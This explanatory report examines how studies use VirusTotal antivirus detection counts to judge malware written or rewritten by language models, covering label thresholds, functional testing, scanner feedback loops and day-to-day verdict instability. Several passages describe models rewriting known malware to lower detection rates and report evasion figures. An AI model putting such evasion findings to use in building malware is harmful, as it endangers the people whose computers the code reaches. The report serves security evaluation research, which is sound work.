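# Multi-engine antivirus verdicts as labels in evaluations of offensive AI

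## What is a multi-engine scanner, and how does it come to grade AI systems?

A multi-engine scanner is an online service that runs many antivirus products on one submitted file and lists the result from each. VirusTotal, the best known, opened in 2004 and now belongs to Google. Security staff use it to check suspicious downloads and attachments. Researchers also use it to build collections of malicious software (malware), treating a file as malicious if enough of the products flag it. Some studies of AI systems have adopted this method to score attack code written by language models.

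In this report, an engine is one antivirus product's detection software as the scanning service runs it. A verdict is what one engine reports about one file at one time, usually "malicious" or "undetected". The detection count is the number of engines that report the file as malicious in one scan.

### From upload to report

Users can send a file to VirusTotal through its website, a desktop uploader, a browser extension or a programming interface (API), according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The service identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte changes. It holds more than 2 billion files, according to VirusTotal's *Information about files*, so a researcher often needs only the hash of an older file to find its stored report, which may be years old. A fresh file, one the service has never received, has no report until someone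 uploads it, and code that a model wrote an hour ago is almost always fresh.

The engines then scan the file. *File Analyses*, in the manual for Google Threat Intelligence, Google's commercial counterpart to VirusTotal, explains that a scan is queued, then in progress, then completed, and that results may be partial until it is completed. A script that reads the report too early can therefore record too few detections.

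For each engine, the report gives a category, the engine's name and version, the date of its last signature update, the detection method and a result name. VirusTotal's documentation includes an example report on a Windows program first submitted on 14 June 2020. ALYac categorizes the program as "malicious" and names it "Trojan.GenericKDZ.67102". AVG also categorizes it as "malicious" but names it "Win32:PWSX-gen [Trj]", while APEX returns only the word "Malicious". Acronis lists it as "undetected" and leaves the result name empty. Even within this scan, Acronis's signatures were eleven days older than those of ALYac and AVG.

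Google defines "undetected" to mean that the engine "has no opinion about the file", while a separate category, "harmless", means that the engine classifies the file as not malicious. Researchers often merge the two. For example, *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts any app without a detection as benign in its model of an engine.

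An engine can also time out, fail, or lack support for the file type. These outcomes don't add to the detection count, but the detection rate depends on whether those engines are included in the total. Suppose 62 engines flag a file, 2 do not detect it and 9 cannot handle its type. The detection rate is then 85% of the 73 engines listed, or 97% of the 64 that examined the file. The list of engines also changes. Meng and colleagues say VirusTotal has 76 engines from 72 vendors, but they found 97 engines across their 971,000 reports. They kept 66 after dropping those that returned "type-unsupported" more than 90% of the time.

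VirusTotal presents sandbox reports separately from antivirus verdicts. A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs a file for a short time and records its behaviour. VirusTotal (2017) announced that it would aggregate sandbox reports as it already aggregated antivirus verdicts, with Tencent's analysis system as the first outside partner. According to VirusTotal's *In-house Sandboxes*, the reports include the files a program opens or writes, the registry keys it sets and the domains it contacts. A sandbox may also issue its own verdict, but the detection count does not include it. In the worked example, a sandbox called Jujubox rates the program malicious with a confidence of 70 out of 100, and the detection count of three comes from the engines alone.

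### How engines decide

Vendors disclose little about their engines, but the main methods are well known. The oldest is signature matching, in which the engine compares the file with records of known malware, called signatures. A signature may be a hash of the whole file, which matches only an exact copy, or a distinctive string or piece of code. Some vendors use fuzzy hashes, which cover chunks of the file and so still match a slightly altered copy.

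Heuristics are rules of thumb about traits that malware tends to have, such as compressed code or an odd combination of system functions. Machine learning does a similar job with weights learned from large collections of labelled files. Both can use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and Meng and colleagues report that nearly all engines use it in some form. Dynamic or behavioural analysis runs the program and watches what it does. They write that this raises fewer false alarms but covers only the code that happens to run. Reputation concerns the file's history: how many machines have it, how long it has existed, and who signed it.

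A new file has no history, and no signature will match it unless it shares material with an older program. So a verdict on newly generated code will often depend on heuristics and learned models, the methods that rely most on resemblance.

### From a count to a label

To label a file malicious or benign from its detection count, researchers choose a threshold, *t*, the smallest count at which they will call a file malicious. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for AI agents, sets *t* at 1. In *MH-1M*, a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) say that one or two detections may be a false positive, but that researchers generally take eight or more as a sign of real malware.

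Some engines are likely to miss even known malware. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite ten existing malicious programs. Before rewriting, their detection rates on VirusTotal ranged from 59% to 83%. One of them, Exeinfector, had a detection rate of 72% on VirusTotal but 27% on Hybrid Analysis, another scanning service.

Ground truth is what a file really is, established without relying on the detectors being examined. Bragança and colleagues note that studies frequently use the detection count to define ground truth. Under the stricter definition given here, those studies have only a label, and one cannot tell from the count alone how often that label is wrong.

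To measure the errors, a researcher needs files whose nature is known independently. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, 100 malicious and 900 benign, and that some threshold gives these invented results:

| | Label: malicious | Label: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 45 benign files labeled malicious are false positives, and the 20 malicious files labeled benign are false negatives. Sensitivity, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of malicious files that the method flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of benign files that it leaves unflagged, 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 80 of 125, or 64%.

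Precision depends on the mix of files as well as on the method. If half of the 1,000 files were malicious, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, and precision would rise to 94%. An AI study that scans only code already known to be malicious has no benign files, so it cannot compute specificity, and its precision is 100% however well or badly the engines perform.

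### Why researchers rely on the service

Labelling programs by hand is slow, because an analyst may need hours to work out what one does, and longer if its author has disguised it. VirusTotal usually returns about seventy verdicts within minutes and is free for non-commercial use. Running the engines locally is hardly practical, since thousands of antivirus products are on the market and Meng and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive. They instead used VirusTotal to track 179,000 apps for a month.

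The free API's rate limits make the service harder to use at scale. In *RawMal-TF*, Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) report that they set out to label a large malware collection with it but gave up because of those limits. Bragança and colleagues found that an app with a missing or outdated report takes three requests: one for existing data, one for a new analysis and one, typically 24 hours later, for the result. That limited them to fewer than 200 apps a day per access key. At that rate, labeling their whole dataset with a single key would take more than eighteen years, so work of this size requires extra keys or a contract. Manual analysis would still be far slower, since one analyst spending an hour on each app would need more than 600 working years.

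### What VirusTotal says the service is for

VirusTotal describes itself as an aggregator of information from other companies' products. It says it can help detect malicious content and identify false positives, which it defines as harmless items that "one or more scanners" flag. By its own account, then, a single detection may well be a mistake.

VirusTotal passes results to the person who submitted the file and to the participating vendors, who use them to improve their products. A researcher who uploads a sample to measure the engines therefore also helps to change them. Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, which now cover VirusTotal, offer paying customers a private scan that keeps the file from vendors and other users. But according to Google Threat Intelligence's documentation, private scans return only the output of sandboxes and other tools, not antivirus verdicts, so anyone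 who wants a detection count has to share the file.

VirusTotal changed the rules for that exchange in May 2016. Some security companies had been taking its results without contributing an engine. Under the new rules, set out in VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), a scanning company had to add its own scanner to the public interface before it could receive antivirus results through the API. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. In The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough* (2016), Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of the antivirus company Trend Micro, complained that newcomers sold products as "patternless" while relying on patterns supplied by their competitors. VirusTotal also reminded vendors not to copy one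 another's signatures without checking them. A count of seventy engines is a less meaningful measurement if some of them copy others.

In its 2016 post, VirusTotal tells users not to derive metrics from its service that compare antivirus products, because some engines may have detection features that do not work in its scanning environment. Engines may also be stricter there than on a customer's computer. VirusTotal says elsewhere that vendors very often configure them specially for the service, with stronger heuristics or trial signatures. An engine on VirusTotal may therefore detect more or less than its commercial version, and a study cannot correct for the difference without also testing the commercial products.

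VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) barred using the service for "antivirus/URL scanner testing". The VirusTotal section of Google Cloud's current terms has no such clause, but it restricts use to detecting and preventing malware and other cyber threats, and it forbids users from publicly attributing results to a named vendor without that vendor's permission.

Professional testers have long taken the same view. Canto (2011), an engineer at the company then behind VirusTotal, co-wrote a paper on multi-engine scanning after a security organisation had misused the service as a substitute for real testing. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes such services as valuable but unable to replace real testing. Read most narrowly, these warnings cover only product rankings, so an AI study can report a detection count for generated code without falling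 under them. But if the study claims that the code "evades antivirus software", the warnings apply, because that is a claim about how well the products protect people.

### Two opposite uses in AI studies

Researchers who study AI systems interpret the same scan result in two incompatible ways. Some take a detection to show that the model made real malware. *RedCode* (2024), a safety benchmark for AI agents that write and run code, includes 160 prompts based on eight families of malware. One of its criteria is whether the products on VirusTotal classify the resulting code as malware. A model whose code draws no detections looks unable or unwilling to produce real malware.

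In the other use, a non-detection shows that the model made stealthy malware. *LLMalMorph* tests how effective its rewritten programs are against antivirus engines, so fewer detections mean a more capable attacker, and zero detections, a failure in the first kind of study, is the best possible score.

Each reading depends on conditions that the scan does not check. The first holds only if engines flag new malicious code and do not flag harmless code. The second holds only if the file is working malware, since most engines will also fail to flag a broken or empty program. Both studies take some account of this. *RedCode* separately assesses whether the code is correct, and *LLMalMorph* examines whether its variants still do what the originals did.

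The two readings conflict when counts are low but not zero. *MalGEN* (2025) had several language models generate malware-like samples and scanned them with more than 75 engines. The median sample drew between three and five detections, depending on the model. The typical sample would be labelled malware at a threshold of 1 but benign at a threshold of 8. Someone looking for stealth would instead note that more than nine in ten engines missed it. *MalGEN* cautions that low detection rates do not make the samples benign, and attributes the rates to behaviour that existing detectors do not capture well. That may be right, but samples that do very little would also draw low counts.

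## What does a scan result show about an AI system's offensive ability?

An evaluator who scans code a model wrote in order to judge the model makes two inferences. The first is that a file no engine flagged is malware that antivirus products miss. The second is that a model that wrote many such files is good at writing malware that gets past antivirus products.

Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the others hold. The file may not be malware, or the products on people's computers may behave differently from the scanner's engines. Even if every file is malware that products miss, the result may not reflect the model's own ability. A person may have written the malicious part or repaired the model's code, or the software around the model may have discarded its failed attempts before anyone counted them.

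### Why engines miss a file

When no engine flags a file, there are four main explanations. The program may not run. It may run but do no harm, like supposed ransomware that lists a user's files but doesn't encrypt any. It may be harmful but unlike anything in the engines' signatures or training data. Or it may be designed to avoid detection. Only the last shows skill at evasion. Novelty still matters to defenders, but any newly written program is somewhat novel.

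Code that looks right often has no effect. *MalTool* measured this by prompting models to write programs with a specified harmful effect and then running the programs. With the open-weight model Phi-4 and no filtering, all the programs meant to download a file from an attacker's server did so, but only 12% of those meant to encrypt a file and 2% of those meant to hog the processor worked. A scanner that flagged none of the failed programs would have been correct.

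Broken code can also inflate other measures that seem to show skill. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese et al., 2026) studied how much malicious code varies when a model writes the same program repeatedly, since variety makes signature matching harder. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced working code in only 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. Yet its code appeared more varied than that of Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, with a mean structural distance of 0.45 compared with 0.35 to 0.38 on the same task. Hortea and colleagues traced the difference to stray English text, calls to nonexistent functions and unfinished blocks of code.

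### Why engines flag a file

A detection is also ambiguous, because the engine may have recognised a harmful program or only matched a piece of known code. *RedCode* assumes the former when it treats a detection as a sign that the model produced malware. But *Vibe Coded Malware 4* notes that malware authors often assemble programs from public toolkits such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. If a model reproduces part of a toolkit, an engine may flag the file even though the rest of the program is broken. The detection then shows that the model can copy code, which is a much weaker ability than building an attack.

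Engines also react to features that merely look suspicious. When *LLMalMorph* had a model obfuscate two functions of the malicious program Exeinfector, the program's detection rate on Hybrid Analysis rose from 27% to 41%. The study suggests that this happened because the model had added a well-known trick for hindering analysis. Engines flag some harmless programs too.

Scan results can vary greatly even within one study. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey, describes early work by Botacin in which a language model rewrote all or part of the building blocks of malware. Some of the versions were recognised by every engine and others by none. An evaluator who scanned only a few could have judged the model either good or bad at evading detection, depending on which ones they scanned.

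### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to write malware. The engines flag 10 of the outputs, and all 10 work. Of the 90 that no engine flags, 50 do not run, 25 run but do no harm, and 15 work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Runs but does no harm | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Works | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

An evaluator with only the scan results can report that 90% of the outputs evade detection. An evaluator who has also run the programs knows that 25 of them work and that the engines missed 15 of those, or 60%. In 15% of all attempts, the model produced working malware that no engine flagged. Someone who counts only the detected programs as malware would make the opposite mistake and credit the model with 10 malicious programs instead of 25.

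The three percentages answer different questions. The 60% describes how well the engines cope with this model's working malware, and the 15% describes how often an attacker would get a usable result. They are related by a simple product:

share of attempts that work and go undetected = share that work × share of working programs that go undetected = 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

A scan alone measures neither factor. It gives only the apparent evasion rate, here 90%, which can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a weaker model also makes 100 attempts, 5 of its programs work, and the engines flag only those 5. Its apparent evasion rate is 95%, higher than the better model's, although none of its working malware evaded the engines.

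### Does a program that builds also work?

*MalGEN* shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Its software uses several language-model agents to plan an attack, write code for each step, join the pieces and package the result as an executable file. The study ran it with eight open-weight coding models, of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on 120 descriptions of attacker behaviour, each for both Windows and Linux. Of these 1,920 attempts, 977 produced an executable. The other 943 failed, most often because of malformed code, missing libraries or pieces that did not fit together.

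Mean detection rates on VirusTotal ranged from 3.8% to 7.1% across the models. About 46% of the executables had no detections, which is roughly 447 files, or 23% of all attempts. How many of these files worked is unknown, so anywhere from 0% to 23% of attempts could have produced working, undetected malware.

The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between models. The shares in the last column follow from the study's figures:

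| Model | Attempts that built | Undetected, of those built | Undetected, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 49% | 48% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81% | 47% | 38% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35% | 46% | 16% |

The executables from the three models evaded detection at almost the same rate, with StarCoder-3B slightly ahead. Over all attempts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced more than twice as many undetected files as CodeLlama-7B, almost entirely because more of its code could be built into executables.

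*MalGEN* offers some evidence that its programs were harmful. It ran them in a sandbox and matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Every sample showed behaviour from at least three of the catalogue's broad categories, and a separate tool found signs of ransomware-like encryption in 33% of samples. But the most common capability was scanning, found in 67% of samples, which *MalGEN* connects with discovering information about a system. Many legitimate programs also inspect the system and list files. The sandbox had no network connection, so no sample could have sent stolen data over the internet.

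*MalGEN* also reports results from seven classifiers trained on the recorded behaviour of known programs. They detected 84% to 93% of ordinary malware and 63% to 76% of the generated samples, which the paper takes as confirmation that the samples act maliciously. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the classifiers' precision on the generated samples was only 67% to 80%. Precision would be 100% if the set contained only malware, so the set presumably included harmless programs, some of which the classifiers also flagged.

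*MalGEN* therefore ruled out files that could not be built, and its sandbox results make it unlikely that most of the rest did nothing. It did not establish that each program did what its description specified. A later paper, *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), nevertheless lists it among the systems that have shown language models generating "complete attack chains". *MalGEN*'s experiments show only that the software packaged a program in about half its attempts and that the programs did several things attackers also do.

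*ORCAGen* (2026), a defensive system that generates malware to practise countering it, uses a stricter standard. A program counts as a success only if it compiles, runs and reproduces the expected malicious behaviour.

### Does rewritten malware still do its job?

Some studies avoid the problem of harmless output by starting from real malware. *LLMalMorph* used the model Codestral-22B to produce 618 variants of ten known Windows malware programs by rewriting their functions according to six kinds of instruction. It scanned each variant three times and averaged the results. The detection rate was lower than the original's for 449 variants (73%), counting even the smallest reductions. On average, the rate fell by 31 percentage points for Exeinfector and by 10 to 15 points for four other programs, but it barely changed for the information stealer Predator or the ransomware Conti.

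The 618 variants are also not fully independent. The study changed one function, then that function and the next, and so on, so each variant in a series includes the changes from the one before. A rewrite that lowers detection early in a series can lower it for every later variant.

To check whether the variants still worked, *LLMalMorph* recorded the system functions that each variant called in a sandbox and compared the sequence with the original program's. A variant passed if it preserved at least 96% of the sequence. The study applied this test to the variants with reduced detection rates and emphasises the four programs for which at least 66% of them passed. For the other six, between 20% and 56% passed, and the simple average over all ten programs is 52%. If each program had contributed equally to the 449 variants, about 38% of all the variants would have both had a lower detection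 rate and passed the test, roughly half the headline figure.

It is unclear whether broken variants drew fewer detections because they were broken. Answering this would require running the same test on the variants whose detection rate did not fall, which the published figures leave out. The Conti results give some reason to suspect it, since removing the malicious part of a program can easily make it look less malicious. The model rewrote functions that disable security hooks and search for drives to encrypt, and only 20% of the variants that drew fewer detections preserved the original behaviour.

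It is also difficult to infer the model's ability from the files in *LLMalMorph*. People wrote the original malware, so the experiment tests whether the model can rewrite malware, not whether it can invent it. One of the study's authors, an expert in adversarial malware, repaired variants that did not compile. The repairs took 13.7 hours in total, less than two minutes per variant, but the results still reflect the expert's help as well as the model's ability. *LLMalMorph* also compared its variants with those of Malguise, a tool that alters malware without using a language model. On four programs, Malguise's variants had detection rates of 62%, 78%, 67% and 73%, against averages of 63%, 72%, 64% and 70% for *LLMalMorph*. *LLMalMorph* calls the improvement marginal. Most of the reduction in detection may therefore not depend on a language model.

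*Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites another of the study's results without its context, reporting that such rewrites achieve "up to 91% attack success rate" against a machine-learning detector. That figure comes from one classifier, one ransomware program and one kind of instruction, and is consistent with 10 successes in 11 variants. It also doesn't account for whether the variants worked. For the same ransomware, Babuk, only 30% of the variants with reduced detection on VirusTotal passed the functional test. The original study also tried two other classifiers but set them aside because, at the chosen settings, they flagged none of the ten original programs, so unmodified malware would have had a 100% success rate against either one.

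Similar experiments continued in 2026. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) examined whether coding models keep their ability to rewrite malware after researchers shrink them. It took three known malicious scripts, had a shrunken model rewrite one function in each, and scanned the files before and after:

| Script | Original | Rewritten by CodeLlama-7B | Rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Python script | 28 of 63 | 12 of 63 | 9 of 63 |
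| Second Python script | 25 of 63 | 7 of 63 | 6 of 63 |
| JavaScript script | 9 of 62 | 1 of 62 | 1 of 62 |

*SecRL-Prune* concludes that the shrunken models retain a meaningful ability to disguise malware. It states that the rewritten scripts still ran and worked correctly, but does not describe the test. The full-sized models did not rewrite the same scripts, so the experiment cannot show how much ability survived the shrinking. The experiment also did not include a scan of the scripts after a trivial change, which would have shown how many detections depended on an exact match with a known file.

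The engines' brittleness may well explain much of the drop. Even at full size, this version of CodeLlama solved only 28% of the basic programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark on its first try. Its rewrite of the JavaScript script changed 5% of the lines, and eight of the nine detections disappeared. If a model this weak at programming can produce such a large drop, the drop is a poor measure of programming skill. The paper fairly describes its experiment, with six rewritten files, as an illustrative case study.

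### Harmful, ordinary or merely new?

*MalTool* has the best evidence that its programs work. It studied tools for AI agents, which are small programs that an agent can call while carrying out a task. For each of 13 harmful effects, it generated 100 Python programs, ran each one in a controlled environment and kept it only if the effect occurred. It counted a program as detected if even one VirusTotal engine flagged it, and none of the 1,300 programs were detected.

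*MalTool* also inserted the harmful code into real tools and scanned 1,300 of the results. VirusTotal flagged four of these and none of the 1,147 collections of harmless tools. *MalTool* concludes that existing detectors are inadequate for agent tools, and the results support that. They do not show that the programs were stealthy, because the engines flagged almost nothing in this class of files, whether harmful or harmless. The file type does not fully explain the lack of detections, since *SecRL-Prune* found that around 25 engines flagged each of its two known Python scripts.

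One remaining explanation is that many of the programs are harmful only in context. A program could pass *MalTool*'s test by writing its input to a local log file, adding a record to a database or taking more than 60 seconds to respond. Ordinary software does all these things. They become an attack when a tool does them without the user's knowledge, which an engine cannot detect from the file alone. For such programs, "undetected" may be a reasonable verdict. But the engines also missed all 100 programs that replaced a file with an encrypted copy that only the holder of a secret key could unlock, and the explanation is less convincing for those.

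*MalTool* thus rules out that the programs went undetected because they were broken or lacked the intended effect. It also rules out fitting to the scanner, since it never used the scanner's results to improve its code. It does not show whether the engines missed the programs because they were new or because they looked ordinary.

The scan results show even less about differences between models. The software kept requesting new versions until one passed, so every model reached a success rate of 100%. *MalTool* says that this makes the attack's reliability largely independent of the model's strength. The models differed in how many attempts they needed, which the scan results don't record. Without feedback on rejected versions, Phi-4 needed an average of 77 attempts for each accepted program that hogged the processor, while GPT-OSS-20B needed seven.

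If a file escapes detection because it is new, it may not do so for long. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a four-part program for stealing data 100 times under each of two sets of instructions, and tested each version before analysing it. One set told the model to make every version different from the previous ones. Even so, a single signature matched all 100 versions of the last two parts, and two signatures were enough for each of the others. The model had varied the internal workings but kept the fixed connections between the parts. The researchers chose the signatures after seeing all the versions, so the result does not show that an engine would have caught the first one. It does suggest that a vendor with a few samples could catch many of the rest, and that a detection count of zero on a new file may hold only for its first days.

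### Systems that can query the scanner

If an AI system can submit a file, read the verdicts, revise the file and submit it again, the scanner becomes part of the system's training or search as well as its test. The final detection count then partly measures how well the system has adapted to that particular scanner.

Luck alone can produce a good score. Suppose that 5% of a model's variants draw no detections, for reasons unrelated to skill. With one submission, the model will succeed 5% of the time. If it can make 50 submissions and keep the best, the same model will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the results are independent. Feedback adds to this effect, because the system can also learn which details these engines react to.

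Research on older malware generators, which automatically alter existing malware, shows that training against one detector can carry over poorly to others. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several of these generators. One, called AMG, learned by trial and error to get files past EMBER, a widely used research classifier. It succeeded 54% of the time against EMBER, but 11% of the time against another classifier and only 2% on average against commercial engines on VirusTotal. Random changes succeeded 12% of the time against the same commercial engines. In tests of an earlier generator, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the trained generator's changes, and to 16 after random changes.

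Košťál and Jureček found a similar pattern in a dataset of altered malware they built with five generators. In one part of the dataset, 98% of the files that the EMBER classifier had originally flagged evaded it after alteration. The generators trained against EMBER did not work well against commercial engines, especially the leading products. Generators trained against other classifiers generally did better against those engines.

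The researchers did not check whether the altered files still worked, and they acknowledge that such files can be faulty. One generator returned the same output for different inputs more than 2,400 times before they filtered out the duplicates. In those cases, a low score from any detector would not have been evidence of evasion.

These generators are not language models, and a modern AI agent might learn more general lessons from the same feedback. To find out, an evaluator would have to test the agent on detectors it could not query during development and report how many submissions it made. VirusTotal is poorly suited to this experiment because vendors may use the uploads to update their engines while the experiment is running.

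### Real attackers face these engines too

Researchers can reasonably defend using detection counts because criminals have to get their programs past antivirus software, and the engines on VirusTotal come from companies that protect real computers. If a model can turn a program that 28 engines flag into one that 9 flag, it has done something an attacker would want. The survey *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* describes work by Pa Pa and colleagues in which several commercial products failed to detect executables that a language model had generated. The products included endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches behaviour on a live machine.

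The defence is strongest for programs that demonstrably work. An attacker can test a program before using it, discard the failures and try again, so a success rate of 15%, or about seven attempts for each usable program, would be no great obstacle. Attempts are also cheap. *MalTool* reports that, with four commercial models, each program that passed its tests cost between one and four US cents. Correcting "90% evade" to "15% of attempts succeed" makes the number more accurate, but an evaluator should not present it as reassuring.

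The defence does not justify using the detection count to measure an attacker's chances. A victim's computer usually runs one main antivirus product, so those chances depend on whether that product flags the file. The count weights every engine equally, however many machines it protects. Košťál and Jureček looked separately at ten products that had done well in independent testing. Most of these resisted the altered files, while some other engines on VirusTotal missed them fairly consistently. A large fall in the count can therefore come mostly from weaker engines and leave an attacker little better off against the leading products.

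Even the same antivirus product may detect a file on VirusTotal and miss it on a victim's computer, or the reverse. One possible cause, which Košťál and Jureček mention, is that engines on VirusTotal may run without the behavioural analysis that vendors perform on their own servers.

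## How much do verdicts change over time?

The same engine can return different verdicts on the same file from one day to the next. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 conference papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 of them relied on a single snapshot, which misses these changes. To measure the changes, the team scanned thousands of files every day for more than a year.

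### A year of daily scans

Their main set consists of 14,423 Windows programs that users first sent to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They chose new files because older ones would show only their later verdict changes. On the first day, 7,197 of the programs had at least one detection. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every program daily until 30 September 2019, a span of 396 days, but lost 18 days to technical failures. They excluded 13 engines that VirusTotal added or removed during that period, leaving 65 engines and about 342 million verdicts.

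The main set shows how often verdicts change but not which are right, because nobody knows which of its programs are malicious. To study correctness, Zhu and colleagues made 356 files that they knew to be either malicious or harmless. They made 120 by obfuscating four existing ransomware programs, and ran each by hand to confirm that it still did damage. They made another 80 by obfuscating two harmless programs in the same way, and compiled the other 156 from ordinary open-source code. They scanned these files daily for 70 to 105 days. Verdicts on the malware changed in much the same way as those in the main set, so the instability is not limited to ambiguous files. The researchers acknowledge that the small sets are weighted towards ransomware and obfuscated code.

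A flip is a change in one engine's verdict on an unchanged file between two scans. The main set had 2,571,809 flips, less than 1% of all verdicts, so an engine usually repeats its verdict from the day before. But with 65 engines per file, each file averaged 178 flips, or nearly one every two days. About 47% of the files had fewer than ten flips in the whole period, while one had 1,054. Three of the engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) accounted for 35% of the flips.

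### Verdicts that change and change back

Suppose we write 1 for each day an engine flags a file and 0 for each day it doesn't. The sequence 0001111 contains one flip, because the engine began to flag the file on the fourth day and continued. The sequence 0001000 contains two, because the engine flagged the file for one day and then stopped. Zhu and colleagues call a brief reversal like this a hazard, a circuit-design term for a momentary glitch in an output, and they call the flips in it hazard flips. Hazard flips made up 1,760,484 of the flips, or 68%. Most hazards lasted a single day, but some verdicts alternated daily, in one case for 19 days.

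AegisLab's daily verdicts on one file in the first two weeks of November 2018 were 00010101010010, where 1 means a detection. The verdict flipped ten times, all of them hazard flips, and the period began and ended with no detection. A researcher who picked one of those days at random would have had a 5 in 14 chance of recording a detection.

Scanning on three consecutive days exposes an isolated hazard, because the first and third verdicts agree and the second differs. Repeating the scan on the same day helps much less. Zhu and colleagues found that repeated queries resolved very few flips. If *LLMalMorph* ran its three scans of each variant on one day, averaging them would have removed little of this noise.

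Hazards matter most to studies that report files with no detections. Of the files that no engine flagged on the first day, only 19% stayed undetected throughout the period. By the researchers' figures, about two-thirds of the other 81% drew only hazards, which soon disappeared, so these files were not all malware that the engines had been slow to recognise. A scan on a different day could easily have changed "no detections" to "one detection" without any engine having reached a lasting conclusion about the file.

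### Why an engine changes its verdict

To find the causes, Zhu and colleagues compared the engine's version and last update date in the scans on either side of each flip:

| Difference between the two scans | Flips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engine had a newer update | 1,710,565 | 67% |
| Copies of the engine were out of step | 83,164 | 3% |
| None: same update date and same version | 380,807 | 15% |
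| Unknown: details missing from the report | 397,273 | 15% |

An update is an obvious reason for a verdict to change, and the researchers treat the 67% as deliberate changes of decision. That figure may be too high, because VirusTotal updates its engines daily, so an update will often fall between two scans even if it didn't cause the flip. An erratic engine that was updated every day would have all its flips counted in the first row, so the 15% with no visible cause may understate how often engines are inconsistent. The researchers have no good explanation for those flips, and could not investigate them with the vendors' desktop products, because those differ from the versions on VirusTotal.

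VirusTotal runs each engine on several machines and does not always update them together, so one day's scan may use a current copy of the engine and the next day's an old one. The effect is small overall but can be large on a particular day. On day 175, an apparent mismatch between copies produced hazards in CrowdStrike's verdicts on 3,739 files, a quarter of the main set. A study that did all its scanning that day would have recorded a different detection count for each of those files than one done the day before.

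### Why waiting does not settle the verdicts

A researcher might wait for the verdicts on new files to settle. In a few of the surveyed papers, researchers waited between ten days and more than two years. Zhu and colleagues also cite Kantchelian and colleagues, who assumed that labels were stable four weeks after a file's submission.

The daily scans do not support that assumption. Only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine throughout. The share of files with no flips still to come was also 9.37% at day 50, so waiting that long did not help. Flips were most frequent in the first week but continued in all 57 weeks, averaging about 45,000 a week. The share of settled files rose quickly only after about day 350, mainly because few days remained in which a verdict could change.

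One reason is that the engines are continually updated. The other is that a file counts as settled only when all 65 engines have stopped changing their verdicts on it. Even if each engine independently had a 99% chance of keeping the same verdict on a file for a month, all 65 verdicts would stay the same for only 52% of files (0.99⁶⁵).

Removing hazards raised the share of files that were stable from the first day from 9% to 37%, but the remaining files did not settle noticeably faster. Dropping the 15 engines with the most flips raised the share to 43%, and keeping only the five with the fewest raised it to 88%. However, stability is a poor basis for choosing engines, because an engine that never flags any file also never flips, as happened with Avast-Mobile, one of the five.

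A label based on a moderate threshold changes much less often than an individual engine's verdict, because one engine's new detection tends to offset another's lost one.

### Late detections and lost ones

The main set contains an unknown mixture of harmless and malicious files, so its flips cannot show how long engines take to recognise new malware. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues studied that delay in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (2020), using files from malware collections. Between August 2017 and December 2018 they gathered Windows programs and web pages from a worldwide repository and from a Brazilian incident response team. If a file was new to VirusTotal, they submitted it there every day for 30 days.

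Of the Windows programs that at least one engine flagged on day 30, fewer than half had any detection on the day they were first submitted. Among the worldwide programs, the share with a detection reached 55% within four days but only about 65% by day 23. The Brazilian programs, many of them banking malware aimed at one country, took 21 days to reach 55%.

Both groups reached 100% on day 30 because the researchers had selected programs with a detection on that day. The selection may also explain why so many first detections appear in the last week, since some programs may have been included only because one engine briefly flagged them around day 30. Botacin and colleagues also report that overall detection rates rose by no more than about ten percentage points over the month, which is hard to reconcile with such a slow start. Their data are good evidence that many detections arrive late,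 but weaker evidence of how late they arrive.

The same study found that engines also stop detecting malware they had previously detected. More than half of the Windows programs lost a detection from at least one engine during the month. Among the worldwide programs, the detection rate dropped by four percentage points between day 11 and day 12. Most of these losses were temporary, since in over 90% of affected cases the detection rate on day 30 was at least as high as on any earlier day. This fits well with the hazards in the larger dataset, although Botacin and colleagues did not separate out hazards in their own data.

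Engines also changed the names they assigned to 53% of the samples. One engine replaced the name of a specific banking malware family with a generic heuristic label a day later. Its verdict was "malicious" on both days, but it probably used a different method each time. Researchers who use names as evidence that an engine recognised a particular program may get a different result on another day.

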